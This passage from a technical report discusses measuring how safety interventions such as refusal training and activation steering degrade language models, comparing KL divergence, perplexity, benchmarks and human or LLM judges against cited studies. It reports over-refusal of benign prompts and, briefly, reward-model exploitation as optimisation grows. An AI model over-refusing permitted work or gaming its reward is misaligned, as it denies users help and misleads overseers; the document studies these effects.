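| What the user receives instead | Compare the replacement with the answer that the filter withheld, on the same benign prompts. |

Testers should also measure false positives per task, because people and software agents often make many requests in a row. If each request independently has a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, an agent that makes 100 requests has about a 5% chance of at least one. If the chance per request is 0.38%, the chance of at least one rises to 32%. False alarms probably cluster in real sessions, since the same files and earlier messages remain in the conversation, so testers should count interrupted tasks directly.

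## Checking divergence against task scores

If the KL divergence over whole answers is small enough, a model's average score on the same prompts can't have changed much, whatever the score measures. Most published divergences are too large for this guarantee to help, so only experiments can show whether they track lost ability. KL has predicted losses well in some experiments and poorly in others. The main studies taught models new skills rather than training them to refuse harmful requests.

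### What a small divergence guarantees

Suppose each answer gets a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The difference between two models' average scores can't exceed the total variation between their answers. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits total variation in turn:

change in average score ≤ total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

KL here covers the whole answer. Total variation is the same in both directions, so the limit holds for forward and reverse KL, and a tester can use whichever is smaller. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, apply the inequality to each prompt, average over prompts and use the chain rule to write the result per token. For answers of up to H tokens:

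change in average score ≤ √(H · KL per token / 2)

A forward KL of 0.04 nats per answer gives √0.02, or 0.14, so it still permits a drop of 14 points out of 100. Such a drop is possible in practice. A model that falls from 50% right to 36% right needs a forward KL of only about 0.04 nats. The possible loss is smaller if the reference model was nearly always right:

| Reference's score | Lowest score possible at a forward KL of 0.04 nats |
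|---|---|
| 50% | 36% |
| 95% | 86% |
| 99% | 93% |

These figures come from treating "right" and "wrong" as the only outcomes, as the section on refusal training did with "refuses" and "answers".

The limit is too loose to be useful for long answers. At 0.01 nats per token, a 400-token answer has a KL of 4 nats, and the formula gives a maximum change of 1.41. Scores between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1 anyway, so this rules nothing out. Even the two runs of identical weights in the section on computing KL differed by 0.0011 nats per token, which over 400 tokens would allow their scores to differ by 47 points. Guaranteeing a change of at most one point would require a KL below 0.0002 nats per answer, or 0.0000005 nats per token.

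The actual drop in score is often well below the limit. When refusals of benign prompts rise from 1% to 5% and nothing else changes, reverse KL is 0.041 nats and the limit is 14 points, but the score falls by at most 4 points. If all the divergence comes from 1% of the prompts, the average score can't fall by more than one point.

KL can be large even when no task score has fallen. Suppose a modified model opens every answer with "Certainly", and the reference did so 1% of the time. If the rest of each answer stays the same, reverse KL is 4.6 nats and the model gets as many questions right as before.

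The guarantee also covers only the prompts on which the tester measured KL.

### Predicting what a model forgets

Training a model on a new task can make it worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measurement that would predict how much a model forgets and settled on forward KL from the original model, measured on prompts from the new task.

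Most of their evidence comes from a small image-recognition network. The researchers first trained it on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. For the digits, it only had to get odd or even right, so any even label was correct for a picture of a 4. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. They compared five training methods, with about 500 runs of each, counting copies saved partway through training.

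Many solutions to this task are equally accurate but diverge from the original network by different amounts. Suppose the original spreads its probability evenly over the five even labels when given an even digit. A network that always outputs "0" for even digits is just as accurate, as is one that splits its probability evenly between "0" and "4", but the first has a reverse KL of ln 5, or 1.61 nats, and the second 0.92 nats. The researchers trained networks on both labelling schemes.

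When they plotted forgetting against forward KL, the runs from different methods fell on a single curve. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measurement accounted for, using a quadratic fit (R²):

| Measurement | Variation in forgetting accounted for |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 96% |
| Reverse KL | 93% |
| Total variation | 80% |
| Change in the weights, three measures | 34–58% |
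| Change in the activations, two measures | 52–55% |

Total variation did worse than KL here, although it predicted flip rates better in compressed models. One likely reason is that total variation is bounded. For the network that always answers "0", it stops at 0.8, while forward KL keeps growing as the network becomes more certain.

High learning rates and long training could raise both KL and forgetting, so the two would correlate even if KL itself didn't matter. To address this, the researchers also changed KL deliberately. They worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL, and trained the network on those. It forgot less than networks trained with reinforcement learning, which had otherwise forgotten the least. This is better evidence than the correlation, but it comes from a network with three layers and ten possible outputs.

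The researchers then trained dozens of versions of a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on maths, chemistry questions or software tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and coding. Forward KL on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. They say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task should damage old skills, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

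### Weaker and conflicting results

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a looser relationship in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained two small models to follow instructions, answer MMLU's multiple-choice questions or solve arithmetic puzzles. They used three methods: supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, supervised fine-tuning on a much larger model's correct answers, and GRPO. They estimated forward KL from 100 examples of the new task and averaged the drop in accuracy across the other tasks, which included two safety tests.

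Each cell gives KL first, then the average loss in percentage points:

| Model and new task | Own answers | Larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
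| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

The correlation between KL and accuracy loss across these 18 runs is 0.52, so a straight-line fit accounts for about 27% of the variation in loss. KL separated GRPO from supervised fine-tuning, since GRPO had the lowest KL and the smallest loss in every row. KL was much worse at comparing the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, where the version with the higher KL lost more accuracy in only two of the six rows. Among the 12 supervised fine-tuned models alone, the correlation falls to about 0.37.

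Part of the problem is that the correlation pools different tasks. The arithmetic puzzles produced far larger divergences than the other tasks, but not correspondingly larger losses. After GRPO on arithmetic, Llama had a KL of 70.6 and its other scores rose slightly. After MMLU training, Qwen had a KL of 3 and lost 14 points. Like flip rates, KL is more useful for comparing models on one set of prompts than across several sets.

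Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the relationship on models that had to learn new facts. They trained assistant models on 5,000 invented news articles or about 3,200 biomedical documents. For each combination of model and documents, they compared six training runs, correlating KL per token on the training text with the loss on two tests:

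| Model | Training text | Correlation with loss in instruction following | Correlation with loss in maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

A negative correlation means the models with higher KL lost less. But with only six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of these does. The results are too imprecise to refute *RL's Razor*, though they also offer little support for using its rule on this kind of training.

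### Divergence on old tasks

Luo and colleagues argue that researchers have been measuring KL on the wrong prompts. Pinsker's inequality limits the loss on an old task only if they measure KL on that task. KL on the new task can substitute when the two tasks are similar enough, which isn't guaranteed.

The researchers trained vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, on five tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, maths, puzzles and financial charts. With GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.3% when tested on each task straight after training on it, but only 48.5% on the same tasks at the end of the sequence. Adding a KL penalty on the current task raised the final average to 52.2%. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the same penalty lowered it from 44.3% to 42.3%. Chen and colleagues found that removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference to forgetting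 in most of their tests.

Luo and colleagues' method is meant to limit divergence on old tasks without storing old data. It finds the weights that moved most during earlier training and penalises further changes to them. With this method, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69.7% straight after each task and 67.3% at the end. With GSPO, another form of reinforcement learning, the average fell from 70.1% to 55.9%. To check their explanation, the researchers had the copy of the model saved after each earlier task answer that task's prompts, then measured KL from that copy on those answers. KL was much lower with their method than with GSPO. This is consistent with their argument, but a comparison of two methods can't show how closely KL on old tasks tracks the size of the drop in scores.

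The two arguments lead to different measurements for refusal training. The new task is refusing harmful requests, and the old tasks are everything the model should still do. Under the rule in *RL's Razor*, developers would measure KL on harmful prompts, where they intend a large change. Luo and colleagues' argument supports measuring it on benign prompts, with answers written by the reference model. Shenfeld and colleagues chose the new task partly because a general model has too many old tasks to test. Developers of a safety intervention face the same problem, but they can at least sample their users' requests.

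### Steering vectors and task scores

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 ways of steering two Gemma 2 models towards 500 concepts. Its test suite, SteerScope, has 15 metrics. One measures how clearly the answers express the concept, eleven measure side effects on fluency, knowledge, maths, instruction following, jailbreak resistance, over-refusal, bias and truthfulness, and three measure how well the steering carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data.

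When a method that changed activations expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt, it also caused greater side effects on average. Stronger steering generally increased both concept expression and side effects. The average gives each side effect equal weight, and the ranking of methods varied by metric.

The table compares three methods on the smaller model, each at the strength that gave its best overall result. All changes are on a scale from 0 to 2. A-PSR learns a steering direction and adjusts its strength at each token. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

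| Method | Language | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | English | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Written prompt | Others | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | English | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| A-PSR | Others | 1.34 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Mean difference | English | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Mean difference | Others | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The mean-difference vector affected the concept as much in other languages as in English, but had more than twice the side effects. A developer who tested it only in English would underestimate its side effects in other languages.

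SteerScope doesn't measure divergence, so it can't show whether KL would have ranked the methods correctly, but one of its results illustrates a limit of KL. Weak steering sometimes improved scores on tasks unrelated to the concept, and steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the gain. KL can't distinguish these cases because at small strengths it grows with the square of the strength, so it is nearly the same in both directions. If a strength of 0.1 raises a maths score by one point, a strength of −0.1 may lower it by about one point at almost the same KL.

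*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) describes the effects of strengthening features linked to refusal inside a model. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts or behaviours. The model resisted more jailbreaks, but it also did worse on several benchmarks, including on safe questions that had no apparent connection with refusal. Counting refusals alone would therefore have understated the loss in performance.

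### Forecasting which behaviours will change

KL can show that steering changed a model, but a developer also needs to know which behaviours to test. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* tracked 67 behaviours and measured how steering one affected each of the 67. The researchers steered three models at five strengths, had a language model score every answer from 1 to 4 for every behaviour, and fitted a line to each set of scores.

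Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a statistically significant effect, or roughly 22–33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20–0.25 points. In the smallest model, steering towards taking initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed only 9. A single pattern, ranging from longer, more explanatory answers to terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects.

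Developers sometimes try to predict side effects from the angle between two steering vectors, assuming that vectors pointing in similar directions have similar effects. Even the best version of this measure explained at most 23% of the variation. One reason is that the angle is the same whichever vector is applied, but the effect of steering towards one behavior on the other can differ from the reverse. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction also failed to predict its effect on refusals, so low similarity is not evidence that a vector is safe.

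The researchers' own forecast uses only text from the unsteered model. They fit a linear map W that predicts activations a few layers after the steered layer. For each behaviour, they also fit a linear probe r that predicts the behaviour's score from those later activations. The forecast for a steering vector v is the dot product of Wv and r. If it is positive, they expect steering to strengthen the behaviour, and if it is negative, to weaken it.

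For the strongest tenth of predicted effects, the forecast got the direction right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. A behaviour's average response to other steering vectors was better than the forecast at identifying the largest effects, but computing that average requires steering the model many times. The forecast is therefore better suited to choosing which behaviours to test first than to replacing the tests.

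### Why severe damage is easier to detect

Perplexity has followed task scores closely in research on model editing, which changes a few of a model's weights to correct a particular fact. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) found that a single edit could ruin a model's performance on many benchmarks. Running all the benchmarks after every edit would take too long, so the paper recommended measuring perplexity instead, because changes in the edited model's perplexity correlated strongly with its task scores.

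An edit that breaks a model is an easy case for any general measure of change, because it disturbs the model's predictions on almost all text. The model then does badly both at predicting ordinary sentences and at answering questions, and these drops in performance are much larger than unrelated differences between the tests.

The correlation between divergence and task scores weakens when the damage is smaller. Suppose a measurement tracks the real damage perfectly, but each benchmark score also varies by about 2 points for unrelated reasons. If the damage varies by about 20 points from model to model, the correlation between the measurement and the scores is above 0.99. If the damage varies by about 1 point, the correlation is 0.45. The compressed Qwen models in the section on flip rates followed this pattern, with KL tracking their average scores overall but not among the versions closest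 to the original.

Most safety interventions that developers would consider releasing cause only small damage. Their effects can also be narrower than those of a bad edit, since a model that over-refuses may still predict encyclopedia text well. So although a sharp rise in perplexity is a good reason to reject a version, unchanged perplexity is weak evidence that the version is harmless.

### What benchmarks miss

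Benchmarks are an imperfect standard against which to check KL, because level accuracy can hide changed answers and losses on other tasks.

Padmanabhan and colleagues ran seven tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after ordinary fine-tuning on the news articles:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BBH, varied reasoning problems | 53.7 | 52.3 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 30.3 | 28.4 |
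| MuSR, reasoning about stories | 39.8 | 40.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 42.9 | 38.3 |
| HumanEval, writing code | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 80.7 | 65.8 |
| MATH-Hard, competition maths | 49.9 | 24.5 |

A developer who ran only the first three tests would have concluded that the training did almost no harm, even though the model had lost about half of its maths score. A single KL value couldn't have shown this either, because it would be the same for all seven results.

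The researchers attribute the pattern to when the model acquired each skill. The last three tests measure skills that improved greatly when the pretrained model became an assistant, and fine-tuning seems to have pushed the model back towards its pretrained state. Across the seven tests, the gain from assistant training and the later drop had a correlation of 0.83. The correlation was 0.98 and 0.94 in two other models and 0.56 in a fourth.

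The format of the tests may also contribute. In the first four, the model mostly chooses among given answers, while in the last three it has to write its own. GPQA scores also have little room to fall, because guessing among the four options already scores 25%.

Chen and colleagues found that multiple-choice accuracy can rise even while open-ended answers get much worse. They trained two larger models on MMLU questions, tested them on held-out MMLU questions, and then gave them open-ended requests from the AlpacaEval benchmark. The win rate is the share of those requests on which the model's answer beat GPT-4's.

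| Model | Training | Change in MMLU accuracy | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised fine-tuning | +11.1 points | 41.6% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO | +14.6 points | 41.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Supervised fine-tuning | +9.4 points | 36.5% | 19.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | +8.4 points | 36.5% | 36.0% |

After supervised fine-tuning on the arithmetic puzzles, the damage was worse still. Llama's win rate fell to zero and Qwen's to 0.4%.

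*ThinkSafe* measured over-refusal in Qwen3-4B that barely showed in the model's reasoning scores. If KL on benign prompts rises while benchmark scores stay level, the rise may still reflect damage to answers that the benchmarks don't cover. The tester then has to compare the answers directly.

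## Checking divergence against human and model judges

Perplexity and KL divergence are poor guides to what readers think of an answer. In a 2026 comparison of ways to control a model's output, perplexity had no correlation with fluency. In the most direct test of KL against human opinion, people's preference for a model's summaries rose and then fell as KL grew. Because human raters are slow and expensive, many researchers now use an LLM judge, a language model that rates another model's answers. Few human or LLM ratings assess how much safety interventions worsen a model's answers.

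### Perplexity and fluency

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, tested ways of making a model write about a chosen concept, such as carrots. They used four models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in a pretrained version and an assistant version. They applied a written prompt, light fine-tuning or one of three steering methods, and collected 1,000 texts of up to 100 tokens for each of 60 concepts. An LLM judge, OLMo2-32B, rated the fluency of each text as 0, 1 or 2. They measured the texts' perplexity with a smaller OLMo2 model that hadn't written any of them.

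Eight model versions, each with one of five methods or none, give 48 combinations. Across the averages for these combinations, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was 0. A much simpler measure, the type-token ratio (the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words), had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. The table gives four of the published examples, with ratios calculated from their wording.

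| Text | Perplexity | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times over | 4.29 | 0.17 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 | about 0.6 |
| A literary sentence about a rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.47 | 0.90 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.86 |

The repeated phrase has the lowest perplexity because each repetition is easy to predict (the entropy effect described in the section on computing perplexity). The question about the carrot is grammatical, but its last word is unexpected, and a short text gives the scoring model little context. Fine-tuned models often had high perplexity because their prose was original. One compared a sound to "the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". Low perplexity can therefore come from plain, fluent writing or from a model repeating itself, and high perplexity can come from garbled text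 or good prose.

To check the judge, the researchers rated 1,200 of the texts themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. For fluency, kappa was 0.62, and the human and the judge gave the same score about 85% of the time. That is good enough to compare averages over thousands of texts. Raters with no stake in the study would have been better.

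The type-token ratio's success may not carry over to safety interventions. Steering often made the pretrained models repeat the target concept, and the ratio detects such repetition. The assistant versions mostly resisted steering, and their fluency stayed close to the maximum. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio would be sensitive enough for methods that do subtler damage. The ratio would also miss over-refusal, since a polite refusal rarely repeats a word.

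### Coherence collapse under steering

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, found that steering can ruin a model's answers while scores on the usual checks barely change. They steered two assistant models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, towards and away from six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and a defeatist persona they called "loser". GPT-4.1-mini scored the coherence of the answers from 0 to 100.

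Suppressing a trait too strongly reduced coherence, and amplifying one reduced it sooner and faster. MMLU scores changed by less than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. Scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, dropped modestly, but only at strengths beyond the point where coherence began to collapse.

Perplexity didn't predict the collapse either. Izawa and colleagues computed it by feeding the steered answers back into the unsteered model. In Qwen, perplexity rose by similar amounts in both steering directions, although coherence fell much more in one of them. In Llama, it roughly tracked coherence. A developer who relied on perplexity would have found the problem in Llama but underestimated it in Qwen.

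Three people then checked the judge's coherence scores by picking the more coherent answer in each of 60 pairs. They agreed with the judge 91.7% of the time. But the researchers always paired an answer that scored above 80 with one that scored between 10 and 30, so the test shows only that the judge can detect a large difference. Agreement was 100% for sycophancy, humour and passion, where incoherent answers often had words in capitals and no line breaks. It was 80% for evil and "loser", where these signs were less common.

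When the damage is small, perplexity and judged fluency can agree. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.2-3B to emphasise particular values, such as social justice or economic efficiency, when answering questions about climate. They also tried instructing the model in writing to emphasise the value, both alone and combined with steering. They measured the perplexity of the answers under the unsteered model and had GPT-4o rate their fluency from 1 to 5.

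| Intervention | Median perplexity | Mean fluency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.19 | 4.15 |
| Instruction | 2.32 | 4.03 |
| Steering | 2.48 | 3.97 |
| Instruction and half-strength steering | 2.49 | 3.99 |
| Instruction and full-strength steering | 2.79 | 4.01 |

Every intervention raised perplexity a little and lowered fluency by less than 0.2 points, but the worst intervention differed between the two measures. Full-strength steering with the instruction raised perplexity twice as much as steering alone but did not lower fluency any further. Differences of a few hundredths of a point in fluency are probably noise, so these results support using perplexity to check for serious damage, but not to rank mild interventions.

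### People prefer text of middling likelihood

Before anyone used perplexity to check steering, researchers knew that very probable text can be bad. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) compared ways of choosing each next token and argued that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, which was 12.38 under the study's model. Sampling from the model's full distribution gave a higher perplexity, because the occasional unlikely token derailed what followed. Methods that favoured likely tokens too heavily gave a lower perplexity, and their text tended to repeat itself. The paper's own method, nucleus sampling, leaves out the least likely tokens at each step and came closest to the human figure, at 13.13.

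In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured the relationship directly by asking 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 continuations whose probability under the model varied widely. Ratings rose with probability up to a log-probability of about −58 and then fell, which they call the "likelihood trap". If those continuations were 30 tokens long, like the samples in the main experiment, the turning point is at a perplexity of about 7. The paper gives three continuations of a sentence about a company's phone menu, and the last column of the table also assumes a length of 30 tokens.

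| Continuation | Log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | −229 | about 2,070 |
| Reasonable | −86 | 17.6 |
| Repeats the prompt | −23 | 2.2 |

Ordinary sampling rarely produces answers more probable than the turning point. For one prompt, fewer than 0.5% of the model's samples were. An intervention that makes a model repeat itself can push many more answers past that point.

The researchers also built a sampler that favoured probable sentences but discarded those beyond the turning point. It performed poorly, which suggests that probability predicts quality only weakly, even in the range where the two rise together. *Mirostat* (2020) instead adjusts the choice of tokens during generation to hold perplexity at a chosen value. The aim was to avoid both repetition (the "boredom trap") and incoherence (the "confusion trap").

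A fall in perplexity from the reference model's level therefore deserves as much attention as a rise, and either is a reason to read some of the text.

### One wrong token in a long text

Perplexity is an average over tokens, so a single serious error in a long text can have almost no effect on it. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove a version of this for the simple task of copying a string of zeros and ones. If a model of a common design can copy some endlessly long string correctly and with high confidence, there are other long strings that it copies wrongly. As the strings grow longer, the model's perplexities on the correctly and wrongly copied ones become nearly equal.

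Their example compares a string of 0s with a string of 0s that ends in a 1. After so many 0s, the model predicts another at the end. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the string has 1,000 digits and the model is certain of every 0 but gives the final 1 a probability of one in 1,000. The average negative log-probability is 6.9/1,000, or 0.0069 nats, and the perplexity is 1.007. That is almost perfect, although the model would get the last digit wrong nearly every time. The researchers saw the predicted pattern in a small model trained to copy and, with more noise, in Gemma 3 4B.

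Their second argument doesn't depend on length. Suppose a model answers questions that have two options and always gives its chosen option the same probability c. If it is right a share a of the time, then:

log perplexity = −a · ln c − (1 − a) · ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.80 has a perplexity of 1.65. A model that is right 85% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a higher perplexity, 2.01, because perplexity heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. At that confidence, the second model would have to be right about 89% of the time to match the first. An intervention that changes a model's confidence can therefore worsen perplexity while improving accuracy, or the reverse.

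### Rewording and changed facts

KL divergence does not measure differences in meaning, as the first section's example of "quick" and "fast" shows. Stiennon and colleagues made the same complaint about training models to imitate human text, because the usual training objective does not distinguish a made-up fact from an unusual choice of synonym.

Suppose a user asks what temperature makes chicken safe to eat. The reference model nearly always replies "Cook it to 74°C". One modified model gives the same temperature in a sentence that the reference model uses 1% of the time. Another keeps the reference model's usual sentence but sometimes writes 54 instead of 74.

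| Change | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The other wording rises from 1% to 99% of answers | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| The wrong temperature rises from 0.1% to 5% of answers | 0.046 | 0.148 |

The harmless change has nearly 100 times the forward KL of the dangerous one. Averaging over a long answer would make the wrong temperature even harder to notice.

A tester could sort the answers by meaning and compute KL over the groups, as the section on refusal training did with "refuses" and "answers". In this example, the rewording would contribute nothing and the wrong temperature would still contribute 0.046 nats. But it is hard to decide which answers mean the same thing. Sentence embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers, take little compute but mostly capture the text's topic. In Macocco and colleagues' examples, the repeated "Carrots are carrot" had a similarity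 of 0.60 to the word "carrot", compared with 0.54 for the sensible sentences about vitamin A. An embedding would probably also place "74°C" and "54°C" close together.

A model trained on human preferences can do better. Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of people in summaries of Reddit posts, attributing one person's actions to another. Their reward models scored the original summary higher 93–97% of the time. The researchers also had people make small edits to improve summaries. A separate group of people preferred the edited version 84% of the time, and the reward models scored it higher 79–83% of the time.

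### Human preference as KL grows

The same study contains the most direct test of KL against human judgement. Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarising models against one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty so that some models diverged much further from the starting model than others. Labellers then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones.

People liked the summaries more as KL rose with light training, but less with further training, although the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually, the summaries that the reward model scored higher were the ones people liked less. One model had a KL of 250 nats, which is more than 5 nats per token because the summaries had fewer than 48 tokens. Most of the safety interventions in earlier sections moved models much less than this.

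Two models with different KLs can therefore produce equally popular summaries if they fall on opposite sides of the peak. The KL at the peak also isn't a safe limit for other interventions, because it depends on how well the reward model matched people's preferences and how much data it had learned from. Refusal training doesn't aim to make answers to benign prompts more popular, so there is less reason to expect their popularity to rise as KL first increases.

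In a test relevant to perplexity, Stiennon and colleagues also took pairs of summaries from the models trained on human feedback and checked whether people preferred the one with the higher log-probability under the supervised model that training had started from. People preferred it 50% of the time or less, no better than chance. The reward models matched people's choices 62% of the time. Using a larger supervised model didn't reliably make log-probability a better predictor.

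Later studies have mostly replaced human judges with models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) records KL every 50 training steps and uses a second reward model, treated as the correct standard, to decide which answers are better. *RePO* (2025) uses GPT-4's preferences and replaces KL with a measure that needs no reference model. Such studies can trace the rise and fall in answer quality in much more detail, but their results are reliable only to the extent that the model judge agrees with people.

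*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) explains part of the curve by proving that the possible gain from optimising a reward model grows at most with the square root of KL, so quadrupling KL can at best double the gain. The gain stops growing when KL reaches roughly the logarithm of the effective number of preference comparisons per prompt, which is only about 7 nats per answer for 1,000 effective comparisons. Increasing KL beyond that risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

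*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses several human ratings of the same items to predict how much people's opinion of a model's answers will improve when developers optimise a fixed scoring rule while keeping KL small. Small KL is also the range that matters for most safety interventions, but the paper studies optimisation meant to improve answers, not to make a model refuse.

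### Rating refusals and partial answers

Most scales for judging text would give a needless refusal a good score. Macocco and colleagues told their judge to consider only fluency and to ignore relevance and informativeness, so "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" deserves full marks. Izawa and colleagues let their judge label an answer as a refusal when scoring traits but not when scoring coherence, and their coherence instructions allowed a completely incorrect answer to score 100. A model that politely refused every benign prompt could therefore score well on both fluency and coherence.

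A scale for following instructions is more useful here. In an example from Macocco and colleagues, an unmodified assistant, Qwen3-8B, was asked to tell a secret and replied, "I don't have secrets to share." Such refusals got low scores on this scale. But the reply is arguably honest, so even with this scale, someone has to decide which refusals were reasonable.

Judges need a scale for completeness when they rate partial answers. Stiennon and colleagues had people rate summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality, coherence, accuracy and coverage, meaning how much of the important information the summary included. An answer that leaves out half of what the user asked for could score 7 for coherence and accuracy but would lose points for coverage. An overall rating alone wouldn't show why people disliked it.

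Raters who see one answer at a time can also miss a problem that users would notice quickly. Zhang and colleagues point out that "I don't know" is a reasonable reply in conversation, but a chatbot that gives it on every turn is a poor companion. Stock refusals raise the same issue, since each may seem acceptable when read alone.

Comparing two models side by side avoids some of these difficulties, but random prompts make it an insensitive test. Suppose again that refusals of benign prompts rise from 1% to 5% and nothing else changes. If people always prefer an answer to a refusal and otherwise choose at random, the modified model will win 48% of comparisons instead of 50%. Even with 2,500 comparisons, the standard error is one point, so the drop is only two standard errors. If the tester shows people only the pairs in which exactly one model refused, the modified model will win about 16%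 of them, and a few dozen comparisons are enough to detect the difference. To estimate the overall drop in win rate, the tester then has to multiply the shortfall from 50% by the share of prompts that produce such pairs, about 6% here.

### How reliable the judges are

The studies above report these levels of agreement:

| Who judged what | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two LLM judges, emphasis on a value (Pan and colleagues) | 59% | 0.39 |
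| People and an LLM judge, emphasis on a value (Pan and colleagues) | 70% | 0.51 |
| Three people, emphasis on a value (Pan and colleagues) | 64% | 0.41 |
| People and an LLM judge, following instructions (Macocco and colleagues) | 69% | 0.46 |
| People and an LLM judge, fluency (Macocco and colleagues) | 85% | 0.62 |
| People and an LLM judge, coherence of very different answers (Izawa and colleagues) | 92% | |
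| Labellers with one another, better summary (Stiennon and colleagues) | 73% | |

Agreement depends heavily on how difficult the comparison is. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed about 85% of the time on the easiest pairs and 65% on the hardest, which consisted of two summaries from the same model. Answers from before and after a mild safety intervention are likely to be similarly hard to compare. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

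Pan and colleagues' figures for human annotators may make the judge look slightly more reliable than it is. They discarded one of their five annotators, whose choices had almost no correlation with those of the judge or the other annotators. That annotator may well have been careless, but was removed partly for disagreeing with the judge.

Random disagreement matters less when a tester averages over many comparisons. Pan and colleagues scored their main method with two judges, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, which often disagreed about individual answers but gave similar overall scores of 15.25% and 15.42%. The scores weren't always so close, and for one of the four kinds of steering direction, the judges disagreed about whether the researchers' correction helped.

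Averaging can't remove a consistent bias, and the wording of the judge's instructions can create one. Pan and colleagues asked DeepSeek to compare the same 50 pairs of answers under three phrasings of one question. It chose the corrected method's answer in 40% of pairs when asked which answer placed more emphasis on a value, 48% when asked which expressed it more strongly, and 66% when asked which prioritised it. More pairs would have made the estimate for each phrasing more precise, but wouldn't have shown which phrasing was right. A tester should choose the wording before seeing any results and use it for every model.

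Length is another source of bias. When an improvement made a summary shorter, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model preferred the improved version only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people. People favoured longer summaries too, and length accounted for about a third of the advantage that training on human feedback had over supervised training. Since most refusals are short, a judge with this bias would exaggerate how much they reduce quality. It would also favour an intervention that adds unnecessary warnings to every answer.

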